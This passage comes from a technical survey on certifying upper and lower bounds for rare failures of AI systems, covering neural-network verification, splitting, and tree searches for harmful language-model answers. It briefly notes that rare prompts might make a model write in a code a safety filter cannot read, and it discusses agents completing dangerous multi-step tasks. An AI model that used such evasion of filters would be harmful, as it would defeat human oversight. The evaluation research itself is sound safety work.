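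In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, the certification company where one of the authors works, recommends the method for failures that ordinary testing would miss. However, both tests had failure probabilities of around 1%, and a million plain samples of the drone would contain about 13,700 failures. At 95% confidence, the drone's mixture gives a tighter bound than plain sampling only if a plain test of the same size would find roughly 30 failures or more. If p were 10⁻⁹, the third term alone would be 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times p.

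### Enclosing the failures

A tester who wants an upper bound does not need an accurate estimate of p. An estimate that is too high will do. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, build a method called Deep-PrAE on this idea. They replace the usual requirement, that the estimate be close to p in both directions, with a relaxed guarantee:

Pr[p̂ < (1−ε)p] ≤ δ.

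The estimate may be far above p, but the probability that it is below (1−ε)p is at most δ. Dividing it by 1−ε therefore gives an upper bound on p with confidence 1−δ. The guarantee also requires that the number of samples grow no faster than a power of ln(1/p) as failures get rarer. To calculate the number needed for a particular test, the tester would still need a limit on the variance.

The method relies on a geometric assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Describe each input by its coordinates, all positive, with larger values meaning more extreme conditions. If an input causes a failure, then every input that is at least as extreme in all coordinates must cause one too. It follows that a single safe input proves a whole box safe, namely all the inputs between it and the origin. Deep-PrAE uses this as follows:

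1. Collect inputs with any method that finds failures, run the system on them, and label each one safe or failing.
2. Draw the box between the origin and each safe input.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failing ones, then adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. The rest of the input space now encloses every failure.
4. Find the likeliest input in each part of this enclosure, and build a proposal with one component centred on each.
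5. Estimate the probability of the enclosure by importance sampling.

The last step estimates the probability of a region that the tester knows exactly, because the trained classifier defines it. An optimizer can therefore search the whole region in step 4 to make sure the proposal covers every part. The final estimate needs no further runs of the system under test.

In a two-dimensional example with two failure modes, p was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Arief and colleagues used 10,000 samples to learn the enclosure and 20,000 to estimate its probability, and the result was above the true value at every setting. A common adaptive form of importance sampling found only one mode and gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative errors were below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. The raw boxes without the classifier also gave a valid bound, but it was up to a hundred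 times looser. Their jagged edge required 64 components in the proposal, compared with two for the classifier's smoother edge.

Arief and colleagues then estimated the chance that a simulated self-driving car crashes into the car in front, whose driver makes 15 random speed changes. The upper estimates were again higher than those of the competing methods. Plain sampling never produced a crash, so there was no true value to check the estimates against. They describe this system as only close to monotone, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

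Neural networks easily break the assumption. Two neurons are enough to compute |x₁ − x₂|. Suppose a network fails whenever this value is at least 1. The input (1.5, 1.5) is safe, so Deep-PrAE would classify every input in the box between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) as safe. But (1.2, 0) is in that box and fails. The upper bound would then leave out some failures and could fall below p.

The same thing can happen in an image classifier, where noise in one pixel may cancel the effect of noise in another. For text, monotonicity barely makes sense, since tokens have no natural order from mild to extreme. It is more plausible in a physical system, where a shorter distance and a higher speed both make a crash more likely. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee when monotonicity doesn't hold, and suggest training a network to map the inputs into a space where failures are monotone.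 The tester would then have to prove that the mapping works.

The enclosure is also looser in high dimensions. Their limit on its excess size includes a distance that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of coordinates. Taking ten times as many samples reduces this distance by 68% in two dimensions, by 14% in the 15 dimensions of the driving test, and by 0.3% for an image with 784 pixels.

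*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the longer version of the paper, explains that "black-box" describes only the system's internal logic. The tester must still know the input distribution and, for the guarantee, the monotone geometry. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews the wider field for reliability engineers. It finds that the strongest bounds also rest on geometric conditions that are hard to check, and that most methods based on surrogates have no guarantee that a certification authority could use.

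### Confidence intervals for splitting

Jegourel and Legay's group favours splitting for statistical model checking partly because it has usable confidence intervals, while the error of importance sampling is hard to bound formally. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, give an interval for splitting with fixed levels. If pᵢ is the chance of surviving stage i and each stage has n simulations, the 95% interval runs from

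p̂/(1 + 1.96σ/√n) to p̂/(1 − 1.96σ/√n), where σ² is at least Σ (1−pᵢ)/pᵢ.

In the earlier nine-stage example, the sum is 81. For n = 10,000, the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.21 times the estimate, so about 90,000 simulations would determine a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within roughly 20%. This calculation is optimistic because the sum is the smallest possible value of σ². The actual value may be larger, since each stage starts from the survivors of the previous one and some survivors may be much more likely than others to go on to fail. The interval also relies on a normal approximation.

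*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) proves that, with adaptive levels, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of samples grows. This justifies normal confidence intervals when the number of samples is large, provided that every replacement is an exact, independent draw from D conditioned on being above the current level.

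Under the same assumption, one version of the algorithm has an exact confidence interval for any population size N. This version keeps N samples, replaces only the lowest-scoring one with a new draw that scores higher, and repeats until every sample is a failure. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) derived the distribution of its estimate in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*.

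We can see why the distribution is exact by measuring the height of a score as ln(1/q), where q is the chance that a random input scores higher. Failures begin at height ln(1/p), which is 20.7 for p = 10⁻⁹. The heights of random inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the lowest of N has mean 1/N. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, each replacement raises the lowest height by another random step with mean 1/N. The number of replacements before the lowest height reaches ln(1/p) therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N × ln(1/p).

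A tester can turn this count into a bound much as Clopper and Pearson did with the number of failures. With N = 100 and p = 10⁻⁹, a typical run makes about 2,070 replacements and gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling with as many draws could not give a 95% upper bound below about 1.4 × 10⁻³. The difference comes from the perfect draws, which a tester has no efficient way to produce for an unknown network.

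Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned this into a test for image classifiers and other networks. The tester chooses a threshold for p and an error level, which determine a maximum number of replacements. If the lowest score still shows no failure after that many replacements, the test certifies that p is below the threshold. With two samples, a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% error level, the maximum is 64. This maximum grows only logarithmically as the threshold shrinks, so even extremely small thresholds are practical to test. In one experiment with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the test certified 71 of 100 photographs for one classifier at the lowest noise level, using about 1,400 network runs per photograph.

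The algorithm makes each replacement by copying a surviving sample and applying a series of random moves (20 in the photograph experiment), so the replacements are only approximate draws from the intended distribution. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the moves are made, the error in the distribution shrinks exponentially with the number of moves. But their 1% guarantee holds only in the limit of many moves, and they do not work out how many a particular network needs.

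Suppose that, above some level, the high-scoring inputs form two separate regions. One holds 99% of the probability above that level and contains no failures, while the other holds 1% and contains all of them. If the moves cannot cross between the regions, two samples both end up in the harmless one with probability 0.99², or about 98%. The level then keeps rising without reaching a failure, and the test certifies the network. The test's actual error rate is therefore about 98% instead of 1%. With 1,000 samples, the chance that all of them land in the harmless region is about 4 in 100,000, but the test then needs far more computation.

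Tit and colleagues compared their test with an exact verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They used two samples, 40 moves per replacement and a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, nine that it had rejected, and two that it had left undecided. Tit and colleagues count the nine as errors and attribute them to a threshold that was not low enough. A certificate that p is below 10⁻⁵⁰ can be true when a violation exists, but these networks have five inputs, so the violations would have to take up no more volume than a box whose sides are 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range. It seems at least as likely that the random moves never reached them. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, but every run could have missed the same region.

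Webb and colleagues attach no confidence level to their splitting results, only error bars from 30 repeated runs, which have the same weakness.

For a language model's answers, splitting needs no random moves and its estimate can be exactly unbiased, but the tester still lacks a tight upper bound. Each complete run gives a number between 0 and 1, so the tester can repeat the algorithm independently and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results with M = 1. After 1,000 runs, the inequality's third term alone adds 0.0086 to the bound, however small the estimates are.

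## Bounds that use knowledge of the system's structure

The defensive mixture gave a bound near p only when the tester could prove that every failure lay in a known region. Such a proof uses information beyond inputs and outcomes, which may include a program's code, a network's weights, the steps that lead to a failure, or a language model's token probabilities. Testers with this knowledge can obtain bounds below the black-box limit of 3/n.

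### Proving part of the input space safe

Suppose a tester has proved that a system never fails outside a region R, and that an input drawn from D lands in R with probability w. Then

p = w × p_R,

where p_R is the chance that a random input from R causes a failure. The tester now samples only inside R. If n such samples all pass, p_R is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, so p is at most 3w/n.

Certifying a bound of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes 3 × 10⁹ × w clean samples instead of 3 × 10⁹. Ray and Thakkar calculate that this is three million samples if w is 10⁻³ and 3,000 if w is 10⁻⁶. If w is at most 10⁻⁹, the proof alone is enough. These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, and they assume that the tester knows D exactly, since otherwise w is uncertain too.

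Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions based on its if-statements. In their example, a safety monitor reads a number x that is usually small. If x is below 50, the program returns SAFE. Otherwise it evaluates a complicated condition that may trigger a fault. DiSE uses a solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, to prove with a single query that every x below 50 takes the safe path. This covers 99.43% of the probability. If the solver cannot settle the other 0.57%, DiSE samples within that region, where only about one in 175 draws from D would land.

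At any moment, DiSE has proved a region, sampled it, or done neither. With confidence 1−δ, the error of its estimate is at most

Σ wᵢ × hᵢ (over sampled regions) + Σ wⱼ (over untouched regions),

where wᵢ is a region's probability and hᵢ is the half-width of the confidence interval for the failure rate inside it. The first sum is the statistical error, which shrinks with more samples. The second is the unresolved error. An untouched region might contain no failures or nothing but failures, so its whole probability counts. Proved regions add nothing to either sum. DiSE always takes the step, a batch of samples or an attempted proof, with the largest expected reduction in error for its cost. It uses confidence sequences and divides δ among the largest number of regions it may create.

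Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 short programs from a software-verification competition, with an input distribution they chose. DiSE found the exact probability for 59 programs. Plain sampling gave the narrower interval for 62 of the 126, but it used Wilson's interval, which does not guarantee its coverage.

The saving also depends on drawing inputs directly from R, which is easy when R is a box and the coordinates are independent. A tester who can only draw from D and discard inputs outside R needs about 1/w draws for each useful one. The tester doesn't have to run the system on the discarded inputs, but if another language model writes the test prompts, generating them may take most of the compute.

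The proof step is hard for large networks. In the safety monitor, one comparison sends 99.43% of inputs down the same path. But many neural networks branch at every neuron, because the common ReLU neuron passes on its input if positive and outputs 0 otherwise. A thousand such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of positive and negative inputs, and a single pattern may cover almost none of the probability. With language models, the tester would also have to calculate the probability of a region of text, and if the judge is a neural network, the proof must cover it too.

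### Bounding p from the weights

Finding the smallest change to an input that makes a ReLU network change its answer is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Verifiers therefore often replace the network with something simpler that is guaranteed to be at least as pessimistic. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, turn this approach into an upper bound on p for an image with random noise:

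1. Choose a box around the image that contains every noisy version of it.
2. Replace each neuron's response with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it inside the box.
3. Combine the lines layer by layer into a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the network's margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one.
4. Calculate the probability that this linear function is zero or negative. The network can prefer the wrong class only when it is, so this probability is an upper bound on p.

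The last step is easy because the linear function is a weighted sum of pixels. If the noise is independent and symmetric and changes each pixel by at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε² × Σ aᵢ²)),

where m is the value of the linear function at the clean image and aᵢ is the weight of pixel i. No sampling is involved, so the bound is sound, meaning that it holds with certainty. A tester can add up the bounds for all the wrong classes.

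Random noise does much less damage than an attacker because most of it cancels. Suppose all 784 pixels of a digit image have the same weight, a. An attacker can lower the linear function by 784aε. For random noise, a margin m of about 120aε is enough to certify p ≤ 10⁻⁴, and about 180aε is enough for p ≤ 10⁻⁹. Lowering the bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ therefore takes a margin only 1.5 times larger, whereas black-box testing needs 100,000 times more samples.

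The method's weak point is the straight lines, which fit worse as the box grows and as layers are added. On a small digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues could certify 79% more noise than a worst-case proof by accepting a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. On a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, the gain was only 16%. For this larger network, they could certify noise up to ε = 0.00264 if p had to be at most 10⁻⁴, and up to 0.00265 if p could be as high as 95%. Such a sharp rise in the bound for less than 1% more noise suggests that the lines have become too loose rather than that the network has started to fail.

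Normally distributed noise is also a problem because it can fall outside the box, and the lines hold only inside it. Weng and colleagues keep the noise small enough that the box extends at least three standard deviations in each direction. The noise on a single pixel stays within that range 99.7% of the time, but if 784 pixels vary independently, all of them stay within it only about 12% of the time.

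Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas proposed a different relaxation in 2019. They describe each neuron by linear and quadratic constraints and bound p with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) tested this method in *BaB-prob*, and it ran out of memory on every trained image classifier.

### One branching step

Wang and Tsiotras tighten the linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each separately. They split on whether a neuron's input is negative. Within each case, the neuron is exactly linear, so it no longer needs approximate lines.

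Consider a toy network with one input, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its output is 0.92 − max(0, x), and it fails when the output is zero or negative. This happens when x is at least 0.92, so p is 4%. A tester who wants to prove that p is at most 5% can proceed as follows:

1. Replace max(0, x) with the line (x + 1)/2, which is never below it in this range. The output is then at least 0.92 − (x + 1)/2, which is positive whenever x is below 0.84. This gives an upper bound of 8%, which is too high.
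2. Split on the sign of x. If x is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.92, so this case contributes no failures.
3. If x is zero or positive, the neuron outputs x. The network fails when x is at least 0.92, which contributes 4%.
4. Add the two cases. The new bound is 4%, and the proof is complete.

In a larger network, each case still contains other neurons whose inputs can have either sign, so a split usually tightens the bound without making it exact. The algorithm keeps splitting the case with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds until the total bounds are tight enough to answer the question. If the probabilities of the cases are computed exactly, the algorithm always finishes on a ReLU network, but k neurons whose inputs can have either sign can lead to 2ᵏ cases.

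David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter (2025) also use branch and bound, but split the input ranges. Wang and Tsiotras compared the approaches by testing whether a network ranks the right class above one randomly chosen wrong class with probability at least 0.95 under normally distributed noise. The table shows the share of cases that each method settled, either way, within two minutes. The result for splitting on neurons is from the better of two versions.

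| Network | Inputs | Linear bounds only | Splitting input ranges | Splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Photographs, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

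Splitting input ranges works best for networks with few inputs, such as five. Halving each range of a network with 784 inputs would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting on neurons works better for images, although Wang and Tsiotras had to leave out some benchmark networks that did not fit in their graphics card's memory.

These results provide little evidence about rare failures. The threshold of 0.95 allows a failure probability of 5%, which a tester could certify with 95% confidence from 59 samples without a failure. Wang and Tsiotras also truncate the noise to a region that contains 99.7% of its probability. To cover the full distribution, a tester would have to add 0.3% to the bound, which is small compared with 5% but three million times a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. A larger region would exclude less of the noise but make the linear bounds looser.

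The calculation itself also uses sampling. Each case is a region bounded by flat surfaces, and its probability is hard to calculate in hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from 100,000 random points. Their verdicts are therefore not certain, although more than 99.5% of them have a confidence above 99.99%. A region that none of the 100,000 points hits could still have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵. More points would take little compute because they don't require running the network, and importance sampling should work well on regions with a known shape, so this problem looks easier to fix than the looseness of the lines.

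All these bounds apply to random noise around one input. They do not cover the variety of photographs or prompts that a deployed network receives.

### Multiplying stages

Some failures require several things to go wrong in sequence. Suppose a chatbot does harm only if the model writes a harmful answer and a filter then lets it through. If a is the chance of a harmful answer and b is the chance that the filter misses such an answer, then the failure probability is p = a × b.

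A tester sends the model 1,500 random requests and gets no harmful answers. The tester also gives the filter 1,500 harmful answers, and it catches them all. These 3,000 tests certify that p is at most 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence:

1. The chance that both tests are clean is (1−a)¹⁵⁰⁰ × (1−b)¹⁵⁰⁰.
2. For a given product a × b, this chance is largest when a and b are equal, because unequal numbers with the same product have a larger sum.
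3. If p is above 10⁻⁶, the chance is therefore less than (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 4.97%.
4. A tester who reports p ≤ 10⁻⁶ only after two clean tests is therefore wrong in fewer than 5% of runs.

Testing the whole chatbot end to end would take three million clean samples for the same bound. With k stages and n clean tests of each, the bound is about (3/(kn))ᵏ, so three stages with 1,000 tests each are enough for 10⁻⁹. (Multiplying separate bounds is valid but looser. In the two-stage example, two 97.5% bounds of 0.00246 multiply to 6 × 10⁻⁶.)

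The calculation requires b to be the filter's miss rate on the harmful answers that this model would write. But the model wrote none during the test, so the tester had to measure b on harmful answers from another source. The rare prompts that defeat the model might also make it answer in a code that the filter cannot read, in which case b would be close to 1 in use even though the filter passed its test.

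*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a hidden condition holds with probability r and makes every stage fail whenever it holds. Testing each stage on its own shows a failure rate of r. Multiplying these rates gives r² for two stages, but the true probability that both fail is r. If r is 0.001, the product is a thousand times too low.

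The gain disappears without any assumption about how the stages depend on each other. The tester knows only that p cannot exceed either a or b. If p is above 10⁻³, both a and b are too, and the chance that both stages pass all their tests is again less than 4.97%. The 3,000 tests therefore certify only a bound of 10⁻³, the same as 3,000 end-to-end tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues attribute the general result to Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, who study software built from components.

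### What a failed attempt erases

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the multiplication to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The outcome to prevent is an agent completing a dangerous task, so a test is clean if the agent fails at the step being tested. They use results from Phuong and colleagues (2024) for a task with four milestones. The testers started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it failed all forty times.

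Because an agent in use may retry after a failure, the question is how many attempts it can make before the 97.5% upper confidence bound on its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

By the same argument as for the two stages, the product of the four success probabilities is at most 0.0881⁴, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can start at B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted calculation without this approximation extends the limit to 185.)

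If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough. When each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0881, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same forty clean tests therefore support only 10 attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that showing the chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts is at most 10⁻⁴ takes about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase nothing. An agent that can save its work would need thousands of times more testing than one that can't.

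Both limits assume that the agent's chance of success at each milestone never rises above its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent breaks this assumption if it learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared for it. The forty tests cannot check either possibility. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Axel Højmark and others that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

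### Adding up harmful answers

For a fixed prompt, a tester with access to a language model's token probabilities can prove that the model is at least somewhat dangerous. All possible answers form a tree, in which each branch adds one token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful answers:

1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most promising partial answer. The score combines its probability with how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful answers.
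3. Extend it with each of the 10 or 20 likeliest next tokens.
4. Show each new partial answer to the judge. If the judge flags it, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, then report the total.

The total is a sound lower bound on the prompt's query-risk because the search counts no answer twice, and any harmful answers it missed could only raise the total. A bad score makes the bound smaller but still valid. The proof assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues, so it doesn't apply to a judge that rates an answer as harmless when it starts badly but ends with a retraction.

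The table compares the results with plain sampling. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens, and each token had to be one of the model's ten most likely at that step.

| Request and model | Sound lower bound | 95% interval from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.052 |
| Ways to rob a bank, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.10 |
| Ingredients of the same explosive for peaceful use, Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 0.26 |

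The sampling intervals are wide because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few complete answers, apparently 12 in the last row. If the true failure probability is close to the lower bound, near 4 × 10⁻⁷, plain sampling would still need millions of answers to find a failure.

The bound is certain, but the judge that decides which answers are harmful can be wrong. For several prompts, Nazeri and colleagues used a list of forbidden words as the judge. On a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, this judge counted one answer as harmful because it named an ordinary networking tool, even though the answer also warned that such hacking is illegal.

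### Why the search gives no useful upper bound

To get an upper bound from the same tree, the tester must add all the probability that the search has not resolved to the harmful total, because an answer that begins harmlessly may still become harmful. The unresolved probability is usually large. If the search keeps tokens that hold 99% of the probability at every step, it covers only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability of 100-token answers, so the upper bound is at least 63%. For an upper bound of 10⁻⁹, the search could discard only about 10⁻¹¹ of the probability per step, so it would have to explore an astronomical number of answers.

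Bounds are more manageable when answers are short and the target failure probability is modest. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most likely unresolved answer and reports lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. It calls a prompt safe if the model's failure probability is at most 10%, and it limits answers to 16 or 32 tokens. In a test on Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, it proved 142 safe and 54 unsafe, and left 104 undecided. The upper bound on this model's failure probability averaged 32%. For Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, it could prove only one prompt safe each. To save memory, the search discards up to 1% of the probability at each step, which can by itself leave 27% unresolved after 32 tokens.

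### Uses of a lower bound

A lower bound can show that a model fails a safety requirement. Suppose one message in a million is the table's request about explosives, and the judge flags only catastrophes. That request alone would contribute at least 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ to p, slightly more than the limit of 4 × 10⁻¹³ per message that keeps the daily risk below 0.1%. The model would therefore fail the requirement, whatever further tests found. But as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a lower bound alone can never show that a model is safe. For the request to Phi-4, the search found nothing at a temperature of 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0, and that bound holds for every model.

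Lower bounds can also reveal underestimates. If a tree search finds harmful answers whose total probability exceeds an importance-sampling estimate, that estimate is certainly too low. The tester can also use these answers to see what the proposal missed, and developers can use them to retrain the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine proofs for single prompts with sampling over prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random from a set designed to extract private email addresses, counted those for which they could prove a leak probability above 10%, and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to the count. For each of the five models they tested, at least 42% of the prompts in the set have a leak probability above 10%, with 95% confidence.

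## How loose the bounds are at small probabilities

An upper bound b can be valid and still lie far above the failure probability p. If n samples produce no failures, the looseness ratio b/p is about 3/(np) at 95% confidence, so for a fixed n it grows as failures get rarer. A ratio below 1 means that the bound is false.

Testers seldom know p, so they have to divide the upper bound by a substitute. Dividing by a point estimate gives an approximate ratio, and dividing by a proved lower bound on p gives the largest value the ratio can have. Without either, the ratio is unknown, even if the upper bound is small.

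### What published tests certify

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a language model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure is 0.57%. Kaur also examines a result from Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2, in which the judge rated the responses to 4 of 328 prompts as more harmful than a standard refusal.

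*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers for simulated robots as black boxes. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, and a controller passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. The paper calculates that 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a controller to pass at 90% confidence, but its own tests use 10,000 episodes per setting.

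In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), one sample is an input of 262,140 tokens that describes about 43,700 events. The sample fails if the model misreads even one event. If the model reads 299 inputs without an error, the certified upper bound on its failure probability is just under 1%.

The table compares these results with work from earlier sections. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Wu and Hilton reported upper bounds, so the bounds in their rows come from applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to their sample sizes.

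| Test | Method | n | Confidence | Upper bound | Estimate of p | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 harmful prompts, clean run (Kaur) | Clopper–Pearson | 520 | 95% | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | none | unknown |
| Claude 2, 4 failures (Kaur) | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 328 | 95% | 3.1 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 |
| Long inputs, clean run (*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking*) | Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 95% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | none | unknown |
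| Walking robot, clean run (GS and colleagues) | Clopper–Pearson | 45 | 90% | 5.0 × 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 |
| Same robot, 81 failures (GS and colleagues) | Clopper–Pearson, split over 9 settings | 10,000 | 90% overall | 1.04 × 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request about explosives (Nazeri and colleagues) | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | about 70 answers | 95% | 5.2 × 10⁻² | at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | at most 120,000 |
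| Phi-4, one request, clean run (Angell and colleagues) | Clopper–Pearson | 10,000 | 95% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 60 million |
| Image classifier with random noise (Wang and Tsiotras) | Branch and bound | no test runs | mostly over 99.99% | 5 × 10⁻² | none | unknown |
| Small language model, token with p = 10⁻⁹, clean run (Wu and Hilton) | Clopper–Pearson | 65,536 | 95% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 46,000 |
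| Small language model, token that never appears (Wu and Hilton) | Clopper–Pearson | 2³² | 95% | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | none | unknown |

Each of the robot's two ratios compares a bound with an estimate for the same controller in the same conditions. A test of 45 episodes would show no failures about 69% of the time, and the bound would then be six times the failure frequency. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is only 28% above the failure frequency.

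Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which has reference values for p, offers the fairest comparison at very small probabilities. If 65,536 samples, the same budget each estimator had, produce no failures, the upper bound for a one-in-a-billion token is 46,000 times its reference value. The best fitted estimates on the largest model were typically off by a factor of about five.

Nazeri and colleagues' two bounds also concern the same model, prompt and judge. The upper bound may exceed the true probability by a factor well below 120,000, since their search probably missed some harmful answers. Their results show how little the upper bound from a run with no observed failures depends on the model. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2, the proved lower bound fell by a factor of about a trillion, but the upper bound fell only from 0.052 to 0.038. Even that small drop probably occurred because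 shorter answers let more samples fit into the budget of 1,000 tokens.

The ratio of 60 million for Phi-4 is the least reliable in the table. Its estimate is too small to check by plain sampling, so the ratio could be too high by orders of magnitude. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is exactly 0, which would make the ratio infinite.

For the 520 prompts, the ratio would be 5.7 if p were 10⁻³ and 570 if p were 10⁻⁵. Wang and Tsiotras used 5% only as a threshold, so dividing it by p would reflect their choice of threshold more than the quality of their proofs. The bounds also can't be compared across rows, because a failure means something different in each. The 1% bound for long inputs covers 43,700 events at once, while the 3 × 10⁻⁴ bound for Phi-4 covers a single answer.

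### Where the slack comes from

Most of the slack in the table comes from using too few samples. More computing power removes this slack, and the amount needed is known. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, reaching a ratio of 1.2 takes about 100 billion samples.

The choice of inequality can make a bound looser than it needs to be. GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to certify each controller's average reward, a score for how well it does its task. In one test, the average over 10,000 episodes was 26.5, but the certified minimum was −273.5. The inequality allows for the whole range of possible rewards, which must have been set at about 20,000 to produce such a wide margin. On the same episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure probability was only 7% above the observed frequency.

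Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it from 300 to 1 would take 900 million episodes. If the rewards varied little, the empirical Bernstein inequality could reduce it to as little as 24 with the existing episodes. For failure probabilities, Hoeffding's bound becomes looser relative to the Clopper–Pearson bound as the number of samples grows. When no failures are observed, Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence is 41 times the Clopper–Pearson bound for 10,000 samples and about 410 times for a million.

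Bounds also become looser when a tester wants several claims to all hold with the stated confidence. GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine noise settings and divided the permitted 10% error equally among them. This nearly doubles the bound after a run with no failures, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. The effect is smaller when there are many failures, but it can still change whether a controller passes. One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes and was rejected because its bound was 5.10%. Without the split, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

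*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same division to N candidate prompts for a language model that screens out malicious requests, so the guarantee holds for whichever prompt the tester picks. After a test with no failures, the bound becomes ln(N/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, this is 3.3 times the single-prompt bound for 1,000 candidates and 5.6 times for a million. All candidates can share the same test data, so testing 1,000 candidates takes only 3.3 times as many samples to reach the same bound as testing one.

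Proofs about a network's weights, by contrast, give loose bounds because they replace each neuron's response with straight lines. More time doesn't tighten the basic linear method's bounds, because the method finishes within a few hundredths of a second. Branch and bound uses extra time to reduce the error.

The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network, though. On photograph classifiers with 32 channels per layer, splitting on neurons settled 97% of the cases within two minutes for networks with two layers, 63% for three layers and 33% for four. The linear bounds alone settled 87%, 33% and 3%. Splitting would settle more cases with a longer time limit.

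### How much a clean benchmark should change a belief

Kaur approaches the same limits by asking how far a clean run should shift someone's opinion between two hypotheses. One says that the model's failure probability is p₁, which is too high, and the other says that it is p₀, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

((1−p₁)/(1−p₀))ⁿ.

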